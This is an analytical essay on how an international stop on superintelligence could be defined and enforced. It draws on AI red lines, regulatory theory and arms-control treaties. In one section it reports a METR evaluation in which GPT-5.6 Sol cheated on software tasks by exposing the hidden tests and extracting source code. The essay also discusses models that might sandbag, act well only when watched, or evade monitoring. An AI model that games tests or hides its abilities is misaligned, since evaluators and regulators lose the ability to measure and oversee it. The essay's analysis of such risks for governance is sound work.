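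The data are poor too. Tests show whether an AI system has an ability but are little help in estimating how often anyone would use it to do harm. Records of cyberattacks often omit whether AI contributed. As attackers use AI for more of their ordinary work, researchers will find it harder to know what they could have done without it. Experts can fill gaps with their own judgement, but they struggle to do this well without data to start from. The workshop concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covered only part of the risk of losing control of AI. That risk has even fewer precedents, so estimates of it are probably worse.

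Some of the same researchers have proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, to trigger a pause or an audit when the overall risk passes a limit. People could see which link they disagreed about and revise it when new evidence came in. But a standard network can't represent feedback loops such as recursive self-improvement, so the method would need to be extended before it could handle one of the main dangers that campaigners want to prevent.

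### What a capability threshold measures

A capability threshold avoids some of these arguments because evaluators can examine the system itself. Scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks between Chinese and Western experts, proposed several such thresholds in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first is that no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This wording prohibits an ability, which evaluators can look for in a closed laboratory. Field and colleagues quote a shorter version that omits "be able to" and so prohibits only the act. Under that version, a developer could legally build a system with the ability to copy itself and would break the rule only when the system did so.

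Other items in the statement would be harder to test. One says AI systems should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator would have to compare people who use the system with people who don't, and someone would have to decide how large a difference is substantial. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes the same complaint about "meaningful uplift", a phrase developers use for biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right danger but doesn't specify a threshold that an inspector could enforce.

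The last item prohibits any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines. This is sensible because such a system would make tests for the other abilities unreliable. But it could presumably also deceive its evaluators on the test for deception.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues also asked their 25 interviewees whether red lines were a good idea for research that AI systems do autonomously. They defined a red line for the interviewees as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits. The team found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and interviewed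 each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025.

The interviewees were divided, although almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. How evenly they split is uncertain, so the reasons they gave are more useful than the tally. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify each person's position from the transcript, and left out anyone whose view was unclear. They also did not measure how far a second human reader would have agreed with the themes the first author drew from the interviews.

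Even the supporters saw difficulties, the most basic of which is setting a threshold that is both exact and relevant, known in the study as the "specification problem". For example, a ban on any model that scores above 80% on a particular programming test would be easy to apply. But a model might reach that score and still be very bad at choosing research projects, or it might be good at AI research and do badly on the test because the questions covered something else. Developers who wanted to stay under the limit would also have a reason to make their models worse at only the test.

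Some interviewees also worried about the timing of a red line. A former researcher at one of the leading companies said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Another former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Officials bound by a fixed rule can't weigh the circumstances, but nobody can talk them into making an exception either, which is a good argument for red lines if those officials are expected to face intense pressure.

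Five people clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. They wanted mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more information about AI systems that companies use only internally. Reports alone would not stop development, but whoever decides on a stop will need this information whatever form the trigger takes, and governments could require it before agreeing on a threshold.

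### A 24-hour limit in practice

A rule based on task horizons looks much more exact than most red lines. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. A treaty might require developers to stop when a model reaches a horizon of 24 hours, which means it succeeds on about half the tasks that would take a skilled person 24 hours, however quickly the model itself works.

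In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

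| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Continue |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Stop |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Stop |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure was far outside the range the tests can measure reliably. The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

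The treaty could specify the scoring method in advance, but each choice has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats a lot gets a lower score, and its developer may be allowed to continue because of the cheating. If cheating counts as success, a bug in the test could halt a harmless project. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so the drafters would have to standardise that wording too.

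METR instead relied on test results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. That judgement addresses the danger more directly than the horizon does, but it is much easier to dispute and depends partly on evidence from OpenAI.

A model that recognises a test could also perform badly on purpose to stay below the threshold, or behave well only while it thought someone was watching. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about METR's test environment. The model's overt cheating was reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, since it might have learned to hide them.

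### Making the developer prove it

The 24-hour rule does not yet specify what should happen when the measurement is uncertain. METR gives intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol under two scoring methods, and both extend from well below 24 hours to well above it. Under either method, a regulator could not prove that the model was above the limit, and OpenAI could not prove that it was below. Work would therefore continue if the regulator had the burden of proof and stop if OpenAI had it.

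The IDAIS statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who should convincingly demonstrate that their systems will not cross its red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. When uncertainty counts against a developer, the developer has a reason to pay for better tests. A noisy test also makes the rule stricter. For example, development of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to stop at an estimate of 11.3 hours, less than half the official limit.

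One of Hernández's readers went further and proposed treating every AI system as AGI unless its developer verified that it could not be dangerous. He would permit systems trained only on narrow data, such as protein structures, systems below a certain amount of computation, and anything a governing body had specifically approved. Another reader objected that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. A third replied that simple exemptions would solve this. Nobody had a nuclear weapon in 1925, for example, so anything built to a design from that year could be exempt. Lawmakers could exempt old and narrow AI systems in the same way, and most users and developers would never have to prove anything.

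The exemptions don't help with new and powerful systems, which matter most. Physicists could work out how much uranium makes a bomb without setting one off. As the first reader acknowledged, nobody knows the equivalent quantity for AGI, and an experiment to find it might produce the system the rule was meant to prevent. He suggested that developers study small versions of a new design, predict what larger ones will be able to do, and scale up only if dangerous abilities are highly unlikely. Developers could then make their case before building each larger model. This approach would be least reliable for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.

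A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof, which sets how much evidence is enough. If regulators demanded certainty that a model wasn't hiding anything, no developer could provide it today, and the rule would amount to a ban on new frontier models. If regulators accepted passed tests as proof, a model that recognised the tests might get through. People who disagree about p* will disagree about the standard for the same reasons. Someone who thinks a missed stop is a thousand times worse than a needless one will ask for much stronger evidence than someone who thinks it is ten times worse.

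Whoever judges the proof also has to be independent of the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post before publication. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR also says that outsiders can't tell from pre-release tests whether models are learning to evade monitoring, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

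Few governments have given anyone that role. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only one of them, the EU, legally requires developers to evaluate their general-purpose models. Several of the others have set up bodies to test AI systems, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on what it finds.

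## When does safety law do better with goals than with prescribed methods?

Hernández and her readers disagreed about whether a ban should set exact limits in advance or leave officials to judge each case. Legal economists already had a general account of that choice. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) separates laws by when someone decides what they require. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is set before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides what the law required when it judges something a person has already done.

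Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study the activity first. Standards cost more to use. A driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and if there is an accident the court has to work it out too. Let D be the extra cost of writing the rule, and n the number of times people will apply the law. Each application costs s under the standard and r under the rule. The rule is cheaper overall when

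D < n(s − r).

If an exact rule costs $50 million more to write than a general one and saves $2 million each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 25 uses. Drivers consult speed limits constantly, so an exact number is worth writing into the law. A law about a rare kind of accident might come up once in a decade, so lawmakers can leave it general and let a court decide what it means when a case arises.

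Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from the question of how detailed it is. A speed limit could vary with the weather and the weight of the vehicle and still be a rule. So when critics complain that a rule catches harmless cases and misses dangerous ones, the problem may be that the rule is too simple, and a more detailed rule would partly fix it.

### A law that people would seldom apply

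On cost alone, a standard looks better than a rule for a ban on superintelligence. Only a few companies and governments could attempt superintelligence soon, so a ban might produce a handful of disputes a year. At five a year, the $50 million rule would take five years to pay for itself. A compute threshold can go out of date in little more than a year, so the drafters might have to pay for a new rule before then.

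But n includes everyone who consults the law before acting, as well as those who end up in court. If a treaty forbade research "toward" superintelligence, thousands of students and engineers would have to ask whether it covered them. If the treaty instead set a numerical threshold that plainly exempted small projects, most of them could find out with almost no effort.

Kaplow also considers how people behave. When they can cheaply find out what a law requires, they are more likely to do it. To include this, let q be the extra chance, each time the standard applies, that a developer misjudges it and causes a catastrophe that the rule would have prevented. H is the loss from that catastrophe. The rule is then better when

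D < n(s − r + qH).

If a missed stop causes a $198 trillion loss, as in the earlier illustration, a q of one in a million adds $198 million to the value of each application, so the rule would recover its cost the first time anyone used it.

This argument for a rule assumes that the rule's drafters know roughly where the danger begins. If they set the limit too high, developers who would have been cautious under a vague law may go right up to it, and q becomes negative. So the need for guidance favours a rule only to the extent that the guidance is good.

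Officials can also apply a standard before the developer acts, by requiring approval for each project. The developer then gets a definite answer, and no one has to set a single numerical limit for all cases. Each approval is expensive, but governments could afford that for a few very large projects. They would need officials who could tell a safe proposal from an unsafe one.

### Leaving the method free

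In safety regulation, a performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company, while a design standard prescribes the method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces performance standards to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid. The article summarises a 2002 workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies.

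They give the example of plants beside railway tracks. A regulator could require either that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, because the railway can use shears, goats or weedkiller. But only the three-foot limit is a rule in Kaplow's sense. So a drafter can leave the method open without being vague. A capability threshold can specify an exact result without restricting the technique, whereas a ban on recursive self-improvement restricts a technique and is still vague.

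A performance standard lets companies look for the cheapest way to comply, and it can still apply when technology changes or new hazards appear. Lower compliance costs matter little for a stop, since a developer can comply by not building the system. Covering new technology is much more important, and is the main reason to prohibit superintelligence "by any means".

The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, says well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than design standards. Most people at the 2002 workshop seem to have been sympathetic to this view, but the organisers couldn't find one systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives, even after asking the participants, searching the academic literature and appealing to an international mailing list. Coglianese still called the superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical,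 even conjectural" in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). The remaining evidence is individual cases, and people mostly write up the ones that went wrong.

Several workshop participants thought performance standards worked best where an inspector could measure the result directly, as with a monitor on a smokestack. Nobody can do this for a rare catastrophe, so companies have to predict their own performance with a model. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company sincerely interprets its data in its own favor. As these models get more complicated, fewer outsiders can check them.

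Prescribed methods can mislead people too. An inspector may confirm that a factory has installed every required valve without anyone knowing how safe the valves make it. Some participants called such requirements a "fig leaf" for uncertainty. A regulator who has to specify a result must at least ask what the requirements are for.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A law that sets goals can fail when nobody checks the results in time, as New Zealand's leaky buildings show. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced prescriptive building controls with broad objectives such as protecting health and safety. Builders could try cheaper methods, and either the local council or a private firm could certify that a building met the code. The Act didn't require inspections during construction. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites reports of up to 18,000 affected homes, along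 with many apartment buildings. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* later put the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at nearly 90,000.

Leaks began to show in the mid-1990s, mostly in buildings where water got through smooth panels or synthetic stucco. An official review in 2002 found that the code contained no performance objective for providing shelter and did not adequately cover moisture from outside. Many private certifiers were poorly trained. Builders could choose a lenient council or certifier, so approval standards fell. By 2003 several large construction firms around Auckland were in receivership, and insurers had largely stopped covering certifiers.

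A leaking wall is easy to spot, but only after enough rain. To approve an unfamiliar wall, councils and private certifiers had to predict whether it would stay dry, and neither could do this reliably.

May blames the government for giving builders freedom without paying for the supervision that should have come with it, not the decision to regulate by results. He calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of this kind of regulation. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar leaks under more prescriptive codes, but authorities there noticed sooner, and Vancouver suspended use of the method until Canada had updated its code. Both New Zealand inquiries also supported keeping the performance-based approach.

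### Volkswagen and the test

The American limits on car exhaust were much more exact than New Zealand's building code, and regulators did measure compliance. Volkswagen still evaded them for nearly seven years before its deception came out in 2015. It used software, known as a defeat device, that made its diesel engines control pollution during the laboratory test and favour power and fuel economy afterwards. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level of pollution on the road. Volkswagen lost its chief executive and faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

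In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines. The engines had passed a test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, but they switched to a dirtier setting after some time on the open road. They released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers paid $83 million, then the agency's largest settlement. Coglianese and Nash think the agency could have anticipated Volkswagen's trick from this experience.

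The emissions limit was clear in both cases, but the test was weak because companies knew the conditions in which the agency would measure emissions, and those conditions differed from ordinary driving. An AI developer wouldn't need to program a defeat device, since a model may learn to recognise a test by itself. Regulators can check a suspect car by driving it on a road, but the equivalent check for a dangerous AI system would be to let it operate in the world, which a stop is supposed to prevent.

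Honest companies can also cause problems when a goal covers only part of what people care about. American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults couldn't open the containers either. Some who got them open left the lids off, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators later required containers to be easy for adults to open. A treaty that only required governments to prevent superintelligence could go wrong in a similar way, because a government could comply by spying on every programmer. A commitment that leaves the choice of methods open may therefore still need to prohibit some methods.

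### From public safety to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further than most regulators in turning a broad safety goal into numbers. A presidential commission's recommendations after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania prompted the work. The NRC issued a trial policy in 1983 and a final one in August 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the policy's goal that nuclear plants should leave people with "no significant additional risk to life and health". The policy also aimed to keep the risks to society as a whole comparable to or lower than those of generating electricity in other ways.

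The NRC then had to decide what counted as significant. According to a later NRC staff paper, the agency set two limits for people living near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. The NRC chose 0.1% although many in the industry thought 1% was more appropriate, which would have allowed ten times the risk.

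Suppose, in round numbers, that other accidents kill 5 people in every 10,000 each year. The limit for reactor accidents is then

0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one chance in two million per year. If 10,000 people lived near a plant that exactly met this limit, one of them would die in a reactor accident every 200 years on average. Nobody could check compliance by counting deaths.

Calculating the risk of death is more complex and takes more resources than calculating how often an accident would damage the reactor core, according to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. Core damage frequency therefore became what the industry calls a "surrogate" for the health objectives. The NRC's subsidiary goal is no more than one such accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, or 10⁻⁴ per year.

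The risk to a neighbour is the frequency of core damage multiplied by the chance that such an accident kills her. At 10⁻⁴ accidents per year, the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is met only if that chance is at most one in 200. It depends on the containment building, the wind and how quickly people leave. A low core damage frequency doesn't guarantee that this chance is low, so regulators also use the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, which also reflects whether the containment holds.

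| Step | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | No significant added risk to people nearby | How much risk is significant |
| Health objectives | Risks of death no more than 0.1% of comparable risks | Evacuated towns, contaminated land, illness that doesn't kill |
| Core damage frequency | At most one accident in 10,000 reactor-years | Containment, weather, evacuation, how many people live nearby |
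| The plant's calculated frequency | A number from a model of equipment and operator failures | Failures that nobody thought to include |

Each step gave engineers something easier to work with but further from what the public had been promised. Regulators still depend on models because even core damage is too rare to count. The 103 commercial reactors that May mentions would together have about one such accident a century if they exactly met the goal.

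Estimates from those models can change a great deal when analysts recalculate them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share a design and an owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then revised this to only twice as likely. The revision may have been an improvement, but a regulator with a fixed limit on risk could have reached opposite decisions from the two sets of estimates.

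The NRC kept its other requirements, including detailed technical rules, alongside its safety goals. The 1986 policy was not a regulation. It mainly influenced broad decisions, such as whether to require improvements at existing plants, and the agency did not intend it for licensing individual plants. Around the year 2000, inspectors still spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine inspections at a typical site with two reactors. When the agency began relying more on calculated risk, 60% of the staff who answered a question about the change thought it would reduce safety margins.

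New kinds of reactor have since shown the value of keeping the original goal. Core damage is a natural measure for a reactor with solid fuel cooled by water, but some newer designs use liquid fuel, so there is no solid core to melt. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) discusses NRC proposals for a broader measure of risk that could apply to any technology. Core damage needed replacing as a surrogate, but the goal of protecting people nearby still made sense. A ban on superintelligence could likewise still make sense after a cap on training computation needed replacing.

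### Could a stop rely on a goal?

A goal works well on its own when regulators can measure the result, society can survive a failure and learn from it, and regulators are competent to judge what companies tell them. A limit on factory smoke can meet all three conditions, but a stop on superintelligence would start with none of them fully in place.

Officials can see that nobody has built superintelligence yet, but they would have to predict whether the next project will, as nuclear regulators predict meltdowns, and with much worse predictive models. Tests of particular abilities can serve as surrogates, but they leave out some of the danger, as core damage frequency does for reactors.

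A stop is least likely to meet the condition that failures be survivable. New Zealand could repair its houses and revise its law, and American regulators could punish Volkswagen. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, there may be no chance to revise anything after a failure. Someone who thinks any failure would be survivable can accept a looser goal, but also has less reason to want a stop.

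The regulator's competence is the factor governments can control most. They can hire specialists, pay for independent tests and give inspectors access to a company's internal systems. May's account of American meat inspection suggests that money wouldn't be enough without better science. Regulators could enforce a limit on *Salmonella* because careful studies supported one. They had no equivalent basis for a limit on *E. coli*, so inspectors mostly checked that plants were testing for it. In 2002 one company recalled 19 million pounds of beef linked to *E. coli* after more than a year of repeated problems at a plant.

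Prescribed methods might still not be enough. Participants at the 2002 workshop thought design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. Regulators can require tested equipment in nuclear reactors, but they can't prescribe a method for building a safe superintelligence because nobody has a proven one. They can still forbid things a dangerous project is likely to need, such as a very large training run, without knowing what would make the finished system safe.

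Safety regulators often combine goals with prescribed methods. American rules for passenger trains prescribe a design in which parts of each car absorb the force of a crash, and set how much force the car must absorb in a test. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also combines a broad ban on superintelligence with exact limits.

Many safety codes also contain an equivalency clause, which lets a company replace a prescribed method with one it can show is just as safe. Builders in New Zealand had much the same freedom when they used unfamiliar walls. In a commitment to stop AI development, such a clause would let a developer exceed the limits by presenting a convincing safety case, so the limits would be only as strong as the regulator's ability to find flaws in such cases.

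## How have treaties joined broad prohibitions to technical lists?

Treaty drafters have also combined broad goals with exact limits, in very different proportions. Some treaties forbid a whole class of weapon without listing any examples, while others limit the weight of ships and the calibre of their guns. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains both a broad ban and detailed lists. Several poisonings since 2018 have shown what the ban and the lists can each do.

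### Any toxic chemical held for the wrong purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon starts with every toxic chemical and the ingredients for making one. A chemical is toxic if its action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of where it came from or how it was made. The definition then exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

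This approach is called the general purpose criterion. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, explains that the drafters never defined "chemical weapons purposes" and listed only the purposes that are allowed. A government therefore can't escape the ban by finding a hostile use the drafters didn't think of. A waterworks can store chlorine to purify water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in shells.

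The condition about quantities gives outsiders some evidence of intent. An army is permitted to keep nerve agent to test gas masks, but testing takes very little, so nobody would believe that was why an army had 200 tonnes.

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. The schedules don't limit the ban, so a chemical weapon is prohibited even if its chemical isn't listed. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals with a known history as weapons, and their key ingredients. Under guidelines in an OPCW handbook (2019), governments considering an addition should ask whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon under the ban's broad definition, or whether its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical. The list therefore depends on the ban's definition of a weapon.

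### The novichok poisonings

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and accused Russia, which denied involvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules hadn't changed since 1997 and didn't list the agent. It still counted as a chemical weapon under the convention because it was a toxic chemical used to harm people.

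Adding novichoks to the list took much longer, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Kelle worked at the OPCW for most of the period he describes. The organisation's scientific advisers had considered novichoks as early as 2011, but could not confirm any of the claims about them. After Salisbury they still found no verifiable data on the agents' toxicity or on how to treat victims. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed an addition in October 2018, and the member states agreed on one in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), 27 months after the attack.

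Part of the argument was about how to write a list. The three countries described two families of molecules. Each has a fixed core and four positions where a chemist can attach a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. Leaving out rings, there are 879 such chains. Two of the positions can hold a hydrogen atom instead, which gives 880 options for each. The other two positions are on the same nitrogen atom, so swapping their chains changes nothing, and there are 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 possible pairs. The number of molecules is therefore

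880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹.

Russia's equivalent entries allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven molecules. A factory manager could easily check a list of seven, but a chemist could evade it by lengthening a carbon chain. The broader version is much harder to evade, though Russia objected that it might include chemicals with fairly low toxicity. The OPCW's director-general found that another group of 14 chemicals proposed by Russia did not meet the criteria. Russia dropped that group, and the member states eventually adopted both sets of proposals.

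In August 2020, just over two months after the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that was still not on the list. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated.

The broad ban covered this agent too, but that didn't establish who had used it. Russia invited an OPCW team, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries sent Russia formal questions, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, didn't address the questions. The countries could have requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool, but hadn't when Kelle was writing. He doubts an inspection would have identified the poisoner and is certain it would have divided the members further.

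The schedules are still useful for inspection because they list specific chemicals to look for, which the criterion does not. The Salisbury attack was illegal under the criterion before any novichok was scheduled. Once some novichoks were on Schedule 1, governments had to declare facilities that worked with them, and the OPCW later added reference data that help laboratories recognise them.

### Using the gap between two treaties

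Countries also argue about the permitted purposes. In December 2021 the OPCW's members voted 85 to 10 that law enforcement does not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as knockout gases. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) stresses that the convention's prohibitions are not limited to listed chemicals. According to TASS, Russia's envoy complained that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it banned, and said that about 10,000 such substances were used in farming, medicine and elsewhere. The members ruled out only one way of using the chemicals, so a company that makes anaesthetics doesn't need a list. The lack of one would be a serious problem if they had banned possession.

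A state can also try to avoid a broad ban by arguing that a different treaty applies, as Russia did in the dispute over Navalny's death. He died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands concluded that the cause was epibatidine, a frog poison, according to Радіо Свобода's *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян через причетність до отруєння*. Russia denied this. Its envoy also argued that toxins belong under the separate treaty on biological weapons and that the OPCW therefore couldn't discuss them (Lenta.ru's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026)).

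The OPCW considers toxins to be covered by both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, although Schedule 1 of the chemical convention lists only two, ricin and saxitoxin. This reading fits the chemical convention's definition much better than one that leaves toxins to the biological convention alone, because the definition covers toxic chemicals of any origin. But Russia had an obvious reason to prefer the biological convention, which has no inspectors.

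### A broad ban without inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The drafters chose broad language to cover future technology. Non-aligned countries wanted strict verification, but negotiators postponed it because of Cold War tensions, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). A country that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

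Even this broad text had a gap, since its first article doesn't explicitly forbid using biological weapons. According to NTI, an American non-profit, the members confirmed at a 1996 review conference that use would still violate the treaty. They could settle this without amending the treaty because its purpose was obvious.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme a decade later, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected.

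In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official, took the Soviet written denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. A presentation from CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes Karpov as telling Alibek that "none of what is written here is true". Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later admitted the violation.

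Adding a list of forbidden germs to the Biological Weapons Convention would hardly have helped to stop the Soviet programme. The programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, which any drafter would have listed. Everyone understood that the treaty's broad ban made this work illegal, but the countries that suspected it had no way to inspect the laboratories.

The history also suggests caution about relying on whistleblowers, as Scher and colleagues partly do in their draft AI treaty. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from former Biopreparat staff. They provided evidence that nobody else had, but it came late and was incomplete. According to a paper from the American National Defense University, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions.

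Governments have since tried and failed to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. One group of negotiators met 24 times over seven years without agreeing on how to do it. A newer working group has to report to a review conference in 2027, and it had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). An AI ban that leaves inspections for later could face the same delay, because countries that dislike inspections have little reason to hurry once they have a ban they can live with.

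### What the nuclear numbers are for

Hernández cited nuclear treaties as a model because they specify fixed quantities of plutonium and uranium, but the quantities serve a different purpose from the one she wants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make or acquire nuclear weapons and doesn't specify how much material makes one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, supplies the numbers. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount that might be enough to build a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

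Inspectors use these quantities as a guide to how much missing material they should be able to notice, and the quantities don't limit what a country can own. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for about 5,000 significant quantities, and breaks no rule because the material is under inspection and for civilian use. A country that secretly put one kilogram into a weapon would be in breach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the bans on chemical and biological weapons as treating some risks as intolerable, so governments prohibit them instead of managing them. The nuclear ban works similarly for the countries it covers, which may not use any amount of plutonium in a bomb.

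The IAEA pairs each quantity with a target time for detecting its loss. Plutonium already separated from spent fuel could be turned into bomb parts within weeks, so inspectors aim to detect a loss within about a month. Scher and colleagues similarly compare how long a cluster of chips would need for a forbidden training run with how soon the authorities should find the cluster.

An exact number still depends on good measurement. Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so they also need cameras, seals and visits. Critics have also long argued that the number itself is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and they say a skilled designer could use much less. The IAEA can still keep an imperfect number for decades because the physics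 doesn't change, but a limit on training computation would not be stable in this way.

### Warships built to fit the limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set exact limits without a broad ban behind them. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy wanted to end a race to build battleships, so they agreed that a new battleship could weigh no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no wider than 16 inches. They also limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships, eventually to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but a country could build as many cruisers as it liked.

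Naval architects then designed ships around these numbers. Britain put all nine main guns of HMS *Nelson* and HMS *Rodney* ahead of the bridge, which saved weight by shortening the part of the hull that needed the heaviest armour. The major navies normally built cruisers at or near the 10,000-ton limit. A ship of 10,000 tons or less didn't count as an aircraft carrier, so Japan planned a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryūjō*. Another treaty closed this loophole in 1930, while the ship was being built. Some countries cheated, as Italy did with its *Zara*-class cruisers, which were well over the limit.

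The treaty also allowed the United States and Japan to turn unfinished warships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The negotiators had limited carriers too, but they had concentrated on battleships, which turned out to matter less than carriers in the Pacific war. A drafter who focuses mainly on limiting today's largest training runs could make the same mistake.

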